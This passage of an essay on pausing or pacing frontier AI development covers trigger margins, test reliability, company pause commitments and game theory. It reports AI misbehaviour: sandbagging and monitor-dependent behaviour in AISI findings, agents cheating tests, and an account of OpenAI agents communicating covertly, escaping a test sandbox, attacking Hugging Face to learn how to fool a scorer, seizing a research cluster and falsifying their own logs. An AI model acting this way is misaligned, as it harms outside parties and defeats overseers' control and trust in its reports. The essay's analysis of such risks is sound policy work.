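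Critics also doubt that institutions could respond quickly. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so a pause may come years late if governments begin work only after a trigger. Supporters agree that the rule and the people who enforce it must be in place beforehand, but they want companies to keep working in the meantime. Some critics instead want a ban on very large models until there is a regulator that can judge them.

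### How early the trigger has to be

The last reply is that a rule with a proper safety margin might require a pause already. Simple arithmetic shows when this would be true. Suppose that capability grows by regular doublings, and that everyone agrees on a danger level. The trigger must then be below that level by:

(testing interval + time to stop) ÷ doubling time + understatement

The result is a number of doublings. "Understatement" is the amount by which tests underestimate what a model can do, also in doublings.

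In a hypothetical example, developers test every two months, stopping takes one month, capability doubles every three months, and models are twice as capable as tests indicate. In the worst case, a model tests just below the trigger. Two months pass before the next test and another month before work stops, so the model's capability doubles. It was also already twice as capable as the test indicated. The margin is therefore (2 + 1) ÷ 3 + 1 = 2 doublings, which puts the trigger at a quarter of the danger level.

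The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Margin in doublings | Trigger as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 25% |
| Continuous testing | 1.3 | 40% |
| Tests every six months | 3.3 | 10% |
| Three months to stop | 2.7 | 16% |
| Tests that understate nothing | 1 | 50% |
| Tests that understate by two doublings | 3 | 12.5% |
| Capability that doubles every month | 4 | 6% |

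Frequent tests help, but even continuous testing leaves a large gap if the tests are inaccurate and stopping is slow. Stopping would probably take longer in a coordinated pause than in a pause at one company, because the test result has to reach the other developers, who may dispute it.

By this measure, Anthropic's 2023 policy had a small margin. The growth it allowed between tests used up all but about 0.6 of a doubling, which had to cover both delays in stopping and any underestimate of the model's ability.

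The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but recursive self-improvement could shorten it between tests. If the doubling time were one week and the other numbers were unchanged, the margin would be about 14 doublings, and the trigger would be at less than a ten-thousandth of the danger level. That would stop nearly all AI development, so a workable trigger has to take effect before self-improvement becomes fast.

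For opponents of a halt, the drawback of the margin is false alarms. In the original example, if the tests were accurate and one took place on the day the model reached the trigger, work would stop at about 31% of the danger level. To a company that had just lost months of work, the pause would seem needless.

Halt advocates can answer that nobody knows the danger level. If credible estimates differ by a factor of four, a cautious regulator would start from the lowest, and a trigger set two doublings below that would be at a sixteenth of the highest. With the same margin, anyone who thinks today's test scores are within two doublings of danger should want a pause now, even if they favour conditional pauses in principle. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about how close the danger level is.

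### Whether tests can be trusted

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how much tests understate capability, and evidence from the past year makes that harder to estimate. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a report on trends. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

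OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's stopping rules, sensibly calls for testers to either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or assume the highest ability consistent with the results. In the formula, assuming higher ability means using a larger value for how much the tests understate it. But that value is hard to choose when testers do not know how much ability a model is hiding.

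Models also cheat on tests. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating and treats its counts as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some cases. In one case of cheating, testers had accidentally set a cybersecurity task that nobody could solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert. This kind of cheating normally raises a score, so it could cause a false alarm as well as hide a real weakness in the test.

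When scores are unreliable, testers can watch what a model does and read the reasoning it writes as it works, but this is getting harder too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

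A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. AISI still considers monitoring useful. In some of its tests, researchers told the model to leave things out of its reasoning, so those results do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. They do suggest that a margin adequate today may be too small for the next generation of models.

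### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when agents in training began using an internal system for installing software as a message board. They also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Their staff rebuilt the system, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

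By 8 July, the agents had set up a new message board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, though agents running the released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers from 11 July, then targeted OpenAI's own networks, where they gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover this the next day.

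OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. They had quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

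The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found some falsification, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

The investigation had limits that matter for any scheme relying on outside auditors. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied a single week. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor with a legal right of entry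 would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

The incident supports the critics who said that models could become dangerous before release. The agents attacked another company during a test, while running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI would have applied for customers. Alaga and Schuett had warned in 2023 that tests designed to bring out dangerous behaviour could themselves be dangerous. However, OpenAI could still switch off the computers the agents were running on. A model that had copied its weights elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

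The incident also shows how a test can understate ability. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries and achieved more than any of them could have alone. A test of a single agent would have missed this. The agents also knew they were being tested and reasoned at length about how they would be scored. They were trying to raise their scores, but a model that can reason this way might also work out when a low score would serve it better.

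The alert also came late, on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. If capability doubles every three months, as in the illustration above, it would grow by about 0.6 of a doubling in that time. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had similar monitors at the time but did not run them on these tests.

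### Whether it met a published trigger

OpenAI's framework seems to include a capability trigger for pausing development. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security.

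Several experts thought the model that led the attack had crossed the threshold. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the model met them on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited covered "all severity levels". Peter Wildeford said that if this did not cross the threshold, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about it.

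On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol had received the lower rating of "High". When OpenAI later rated Astra Critical, it called Astra the first model to reach that level, which implies that the research model behind the attack never received the rating. A trigger that experts and the company interpret so differently after a real attack is too vague to bind anyone. Under a coordinated scheme, every competitor would have to stop based on the same wording.

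### The pause that followed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development because of safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra's abilities.

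OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before its *Path to Astra* (2026) publicly confirmed that the trigger had been met. The paper announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. The framework binds only OpenAI, so it did not require competitors to stop.

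OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer. In tests where models could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, did so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But a model that recognised the test could have produced the same result, and it is hard to tell from the score alone whether that or better training explains the improvement.

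Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework now that models were approaching the thresholds in it. Two days later, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a ControlAI post by Bilge and Andrea Miotti (2026), cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether models met those thresholds. The rewrite may improve the rules, since the old ones were vague and barely covered incidents during testing. But if a company revises its thresholds as its models reach them, outsiders have little reason to rely on the new ones.

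A new OpenAI rule could be a model for broader ones. When the company's monitors raise a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The burden of proof falls on the people who want to continue, as halt advocates would like, but work goes on normally until there is an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The rule pauses a single activity, not a whole programme, and it depends on the kind of monitoring that AISI expects to become less reliable.

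AISI paused some of its own work after a separate incident, in which agents in a cybersecurity test took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the Institute suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designed the tests. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of the work. AISI's conditions for resuming were public and specific, which made them easier to check than OpenAI's. But while the riskiest tests were suspended, AISI had less evidence about the capabilities that a trigger would need to detect.

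Someone also has to record incidents for a rule based on them to work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies. If each triggered a pause, development would hardly ever resume, so the rule would have to define which incidents are serious enough to trigger one. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May might not have met such a definition, although it turned out to be the most useful warning.

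### Waiting for another warning

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who leads ControlAI's campaign to prohibit superintelligence, urges governments to act now rather than wait for another. Legislators in the United States and Britain had already proposed bans by then, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Waiting makes sense only if the next warning also comes before the danger point and leaves enough time to respond. The margin calculation gives Miotti some support, because with a short doubling time or a large understatement, the next warning can be the last one before the danger point.

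Opponents object to restricting people's work over something that has not happened. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the American bill as punishing present AI for what future AI might do. A conditional pause avoids much of this objection, and sceptics would find it harder to dismiss if they had agreed in advance to the test that triggered it.

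The summer of 2026 was a small test of both positions. OpenAI first paused training for safety reasons only after it had evidence from a real attack and Astra's test results. That favours waiting. But supporters of conditional pauses also expected clear evidence to produce longer pauses, and this one lasted a few weeks and covered part of one company's work. The attack did limited damage, so a worse one might produce a stronger response.

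Miotti's argument is more persuasive against waiting to make rules than against waiting to apply them. Governments could decide now which test results and incidents require a pause, give an outside body the power to impose it, and make developers prove that work can safely resume. Companies could then continue until a trigger was met. If such a rule had been in force in July, the research model's training would have stopped without an argument about the meaning of "Critical", and OpenAI could not have decided on its own when to restart. People who think the danger level is less than two doublings away would still consider such a pause too late.

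## One company pausing on condition that others follow

Until a law or a contract binds every developer, a company that wants a pause has to begin with its own work. It could make any of these promises:

- A reciprocal promise: "we will pause if everyone pauses". The company carries on until the others agree.
- A provisional pause: "we pause now and resume if nobody follows".
- An unconditional stop: "we stop whatever others do".

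Reciprocal promises, provisional pauses and unconditional stops differ mainly in what a company loses if its rivals keep going. A company that has only promised to pause if others do loses nothing, one that has paused provisionally loses some months, and one that has stopped unconditionally loses its place at the frontier.

### Protests asking for a reciprocal promise

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. In a statement reproduced by Remmelt (2025) in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called the race between AI companies an emergency. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do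 the same.

Accounts of Reichstadter's demand differ. The SF Standard (2025) reported that he also wanted a halt on condition that others paused, while Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* said his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged an immediate halt. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded at first. Trazzi later made a documentary about the protest and wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that some DeepMind employees had supported it.

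People who argued about the strikes online disagreed over whether the promise was worth having. One defender thought the demand was clever because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, since the other companies would never agree. A critic argued that if the others would never agree without government intervention, the promise would change nothing. A single promise probably would change very little, but if several companies made it, each would find it harder to blame the others for the race.

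In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis came close to promising a conditional pause. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he answered, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), adding that he had always dreamed of companies collaborating scientifically as AGI approached. This was his opinion and did not commit DeepMind to anything. He stepped down as chief executive in August, as Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported, so someone else would now have to make any such promise for the company.

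Amodei was more guarded. He and Hassabis spoke at Davos in a World Economic Forum session called "The Day After AGI". When the moderator suggested that Amodei could just slow down, he said he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* quotes him as saying that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to reach.

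In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed publicly the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Hassabis thought the details needed work but called the direction "correct", according to the Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The executives who agreed were endorsing a slower pace, which is much less than a pause, and the companies wanted the government to enforce it for everyone.

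*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, Amodei had written that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". A reliable way to check on China might make a pause feasible, but would not make a pause desirable to someone who thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the risk of continuing. His condition is also much harder to meet than Trazzi's. A reciprocal promise that requires more parties is safer to make and less likely to have to be kept.

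### Irving's provisional pause

In a proposal published on 3 November 2026, Geoffrey Irving describes a frontier company announcing that it has stopped research to make models more capable, without waiting for other companies to stop. At a minimum, the company would stop all frontier training runs. In a stricter version, it would also stop small-scale experiments aimed at improving capability.

The company would define the pause itself, in terms of its existing teams and projects. Irving argues that this is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors and disrupts other work less. The company would also offer to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time and make it more compatible with what they do. Staff who had been making models more capable would move to alignment or products. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would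 resume training.

These terms spare the company much of the harm of pausing, because it keeps its researchers and can still sell and improve its products. It also avoids the competition-law problem of a joint pause, at least at first, because it decides alone.

Irving disputes that a promise to pause if rivals do is easier to keep than an unconditional pause, even though the company gives up nothing until its rivals act. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, which he thinks companies seldom do. Suppose one rival says it has stopped its largest training runs but continues smaller experiments, while another says nothing and has released no model for three months. Managers with a product to finish would have a strong incentive to decide that their rivals had not all paused. An unconditional pause only requires the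 company to instruct its own staff.

Irving's plan only partly avoids the problem, because the company must eventually decide whether anyone has followed. But its work remains stopped until it decides, whereas under a reciprocal promise the work would continue. An impatient board could still declare the attempt a failure after a few weeks, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier pause promise is a reason to worry about that. The company could guard against this by announcing in advance how long it would wait and what would count as following, such as two named rivals stopping all training runs above a stated size.

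Rivals also have to believe that the pause is real. The researcher David Manheim argues that a halt by one company or country is not credible without assurances. Rob Bensinger calls this claim too strong in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* He supports a voluntary, temporary moratorium, but doubts that it would do much by itself to improve humanity's chances.

The price of waiting depends on how close the competitors are. Amodei has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. At that distance, a provisional pause of three months could cost the leader its whole lead over American rivals but only part of its lead over Chinese ones. (The six-week delay he was describing was not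 a pause of Irving's kind, since its end did not depend on what rivals did.)

A country could do something similar. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he proposes that the United States then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China. A government would have an advantage over Irving's company because it could stop all its domestic developers at once.

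### The argument over SURA

Scott Alexander has long complained that people confuse a mutual pause with an unconditional stop. In his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America and China both stop training new models while existing ones keep running. The opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses.

More recently, Alexander has criticised people who do want an unconditional stop. He calls their strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By the definition Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, the strategy applies to companies, employees and countries that take the alignment problem seriously. The companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. The employees should resign, including those who work on alignment. The countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress,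 even if they expect others to continue.

Alexander's own first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. If nobody can agree on a global pause, he wants to be able to fall back on what he calls Plan C. (His "Plan A" is any plan that works for a global pause, including the US-China slowdown from which he takes the name.) Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out Plan C step by step in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026):

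1. The careful companies race to get as far ahead of the careless ones as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander expects a global pause to fail, and he thinks a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. If the careful companies have stopped and their safety researchers have resigned, nobody will be left to carry out that plan. He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of these claims: alignment is almost hopeless, at least during a race; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause.

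Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause will probably fail and people need something to fall back on. But he doubts that SURA does the fallback much harm. He accepts that an extreme version, fully carried out, would hurt Plan C, but he expects reasonable versions to help on balance. He also thinks the two efforts complement each other, since some people can campaign for a pause while others prepare for its failure. His argument is persuasive for small steps, because a few public resignations would not destroy the careful companies, and a careful company that paused provisionally could still return to the race.

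Buterin objects more fundamentally that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for acceleration: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He reminds Alexander of an essay from the 2010s that favored "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for those who are right, over violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone. Racing is open to anyone who thinks they are the good side. If American and Chinese companies all think so and follow Plan C, they will end up in the race that each says it wants to avoid.

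The plan also depends on a long lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is following a similar strategy and will probably have less than a month to spend on safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If either is roughly right, the pause in Plan C would be far too short, and the race beforehand would have brought the danger closer.

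Alexander replied to Buterin that he had always preferred a mutual pause, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to arrange one. If attempts at a bargain fail, he does not think people should press the better side to surrender. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

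In Alexander's examples, a victory for the better side would be tolerable, whereas in Pace's, either side would do something terrible by winning. Pace's comparison works better as advice to governments, which could stop both companies, than to a company that can stop only itself. It does not show that the careful company makes matters worse by competing, which is what the two men disagree about.

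Nicholas Decker also opposes SURA, but he is much less worried about AI. His post, *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), carries a sponsor's message from Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, though he writes that his views are entirely independent of it. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. He thinks the huge amounts of computing that new models need rule out a sudden leap, and that there are too few robots for an AI to survive a catastrophe it caused. In the meantime, he wants careful companies to keep their lead so that they can take costly precautions later. He expects that if they paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

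Decker also warns that companies will treat talk of danger as a trick if the people raising it would not accept AI on any terms. Halt advocates could answer this by stating a condition for resuming development and keeping to it. But he argues that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, because people would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. A pause until then would therefore be permanent. He weakens this argument by pointing out that people communicate well enough even though they can never prove that they understand one another's words. A pause could likewise end when alignment works well enough, without proof that it is solved.

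### A game between two companies

A simple game shows when each promise makes sense. Two companies must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are the values one company places on each outcome, counting both its profits and the risk of catastrophe.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

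Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. The expected payoff is 4*p* for pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing, so pausing is better if *p* is above two thirds. This is a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's example of two countries. If each company thinks the other is only 60% likely to pause, both will race.

If a company instead gets 5 by racing while its rival pauses, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival pauses. This is more than the 4*p* expected from pausing, even if the rival is certain to pause. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both paused.

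Extra competitors make the first game harder. If one racing company is enough to spoil the pause, every rival has to pause. With five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all of them do is only 59%, which is below two thirds.

A provisional pause limits the company's loss if its rival doesn't follow, so the company can pause with less confidence that the rival will. Suppose that pausing alone for a few months and then resuming has a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0. In the first game, a one-in-three chance that the rival will pause is then enough to justify pausing.

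The threat to resume also gives the rival a reason to pause. If the rival keeps racing, it gets a head start of only a few months, worth perhaps 2.5, before the first company returns. Pausing too would be worth 4. Racing alone for good might be worth 5, but the rival can count on that only if the first company stops unconditionally. A company that wants others to follow therefore has a strong reason to prefer Irving's version, provided the rival can tell that the pause is real and believes it will end if nobody joins.

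### How beliefs about risk change the game

The two games differ in whether a company would rather win the race alone or have everyone pause. Suppose a company assigns a catastrophe a value of zero, thinks a mutual pause would leave a 5% risk of one, and values winning alone 25% more than sharing the market. It will prefer the mutual pause only if it thinks racing alone carries a risk above 24%. If it values winning alone twice as much as sharing, the risk has to exceed about 53%. A company can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still prefer to race alone, as in the second game.

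Alexander's view fits the first game. He would most like everyone to pause, and he thinks the worst outcome would be for a careful company to stop while a careless one continues. Decker expects no existential danger for at least three years, so for now he would see little safety benefit in pausing compared with the rewards of winning. wolajacy, who fears that a pause would become an AI winter, would assign a lower value to a mutual pause. If that value fell below 2, a company would rather both raced than both paused, so a rival's promise to pause would not persuade it to stop.

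An unconditional stop makes sense in a game with different payoffs. Someone convinced that superintelligence built soon will kill everyone, whoever builds it, would value racing at close to zero whether or not the rival races. They would value stopping slightly more, because it might slow the race a little or alarm governments. Pausing is then the better choice at any value of *p*. Alexander and the supporters of SURA thus disagree more about whether a careful company reduces the danger by staying in the race than about whether a mutual pause would be good.

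### What verification changes

Verification makes cheating less attractive and reduces the harm to a company whose rival cheats. Suppose one company secretly races during a pause. If inspectors catch it before it has gained much, the other company resumes and both get 2, as if they had raced from the start. If inspectors miss it, the cheat gets the full value of racing alone and the honest company gets 0. The next table shows how likely the rival must be to pause before pausing becomes the better choice.

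| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | If racing alone pays 3 | If racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Pausing is never better |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the prisoner's dilemma becomes as favourable to pausing as the original stag hunt was without inspections. When the payoff from racing alone is 5, they must catch more than a third of cheats to make any difference. They must also work quickly, because finding a secret training run after the cheat has won cannot restore the honest company's position.

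Inspections would also reduce the ambiguity that worries Irving, because a finding that every rival has stopped training runs above an agreed size is much easier to act on than rumours and press releases. If inspectors could reliably establish this, a reciprocal promise would be safe in both games. A company that signed would get 4 if its rival signed too. Otherwise they would race and it would get 2, as it would have without signing. A chief executive who says they would pause if others did would then have little reason not to sign, unless they distrusted the inspectors or did not really want a pause.

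## Waiting periods and limits on research compute

Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI models become more capable without stopping development. Companies continue to train and sell models, so nobody has to negotiate how work will restart, but people must still agree on what to restrict and how severely. One proposal is a waiting period, a required delay before a company may use a new model to help build its successors. Another is a cap on the share of compute a company uses to make its models more capable.

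The idea gained support inside the AI companies in the summer of 2026. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The employees' open letter followed in late July. Over 1,000 people who work on frontier AI signed it, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

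### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out his September call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, roughly the access that its own employees have. The team checks whether the company follows its safety practices, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished models.
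2. Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two partly depend on it, because companies that agree to slow down need someone who can tell them whether the other companies are slowing down too.

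Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build the next ones. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no worse aligned than those, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

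He still thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had no good use for the time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

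This explains why he would rather slow down now than in 2023, but it covers only one use of the time gained. Amodei himself says that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation. A slowdown in 2023 would have done the same, and governments could have used the years since then to set up the inspections and laws that he now wants quickly.

Amodei continues to oppose a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The fear of authoritarian states is a much stronger reason to oppose a pause by one side than a joint one, and slowing down also delays the benefits, though by less than a pause would. He and halt advocates disagree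 mostly about whether careful companies can make the risk "very small" while they continue to build more capable models.

### The proposed law

The November essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
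- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Models that crossed certain capability thresholds could not be trained or used unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants the law to be a minimum standard that individual states could exceed in most areas. He also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

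The newest part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he describes as a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data or to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks models may soon be able to do this and that letting them would be dangerous. He would separate the two ends with a waiting period. A company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

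### Why a short wait may matter more later

A waiting period has little effect while models improve slowly, because the newest model is only slightly better at research than the one before it, but the effect grows as self-improvement speeds up. Suppose research speed is proportional to the help AI models give, and this help doubles every *T* days. A company that must wait *L* days to use a new model then works at 2^(−*L*/*T*) of the speed it could reach with its newest model.

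| Time for the models' help to double | Loss of speed with a 14-day wait | Loss of speed with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3% | 13% |
| 75 days | 12% | 50% |
| 30 days | 28% | 82% |

Each row of the table describes a single point in time. A waiting period would also slow the doubling itself, so a company that had followed one from the start would take longer to reach the bottom row. The table shows why a waiting period could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. It would slow development very little if AI progress remained gradual, but sharply if an explosion began.

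The effect of a waiting period depends largely on what counts as a model with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could make a series of upgrades too small to trigger the waiting period and use each one immediately. It could also use a rival's new model for its research unless the rule covered that too.

### What Anthropic did on its own

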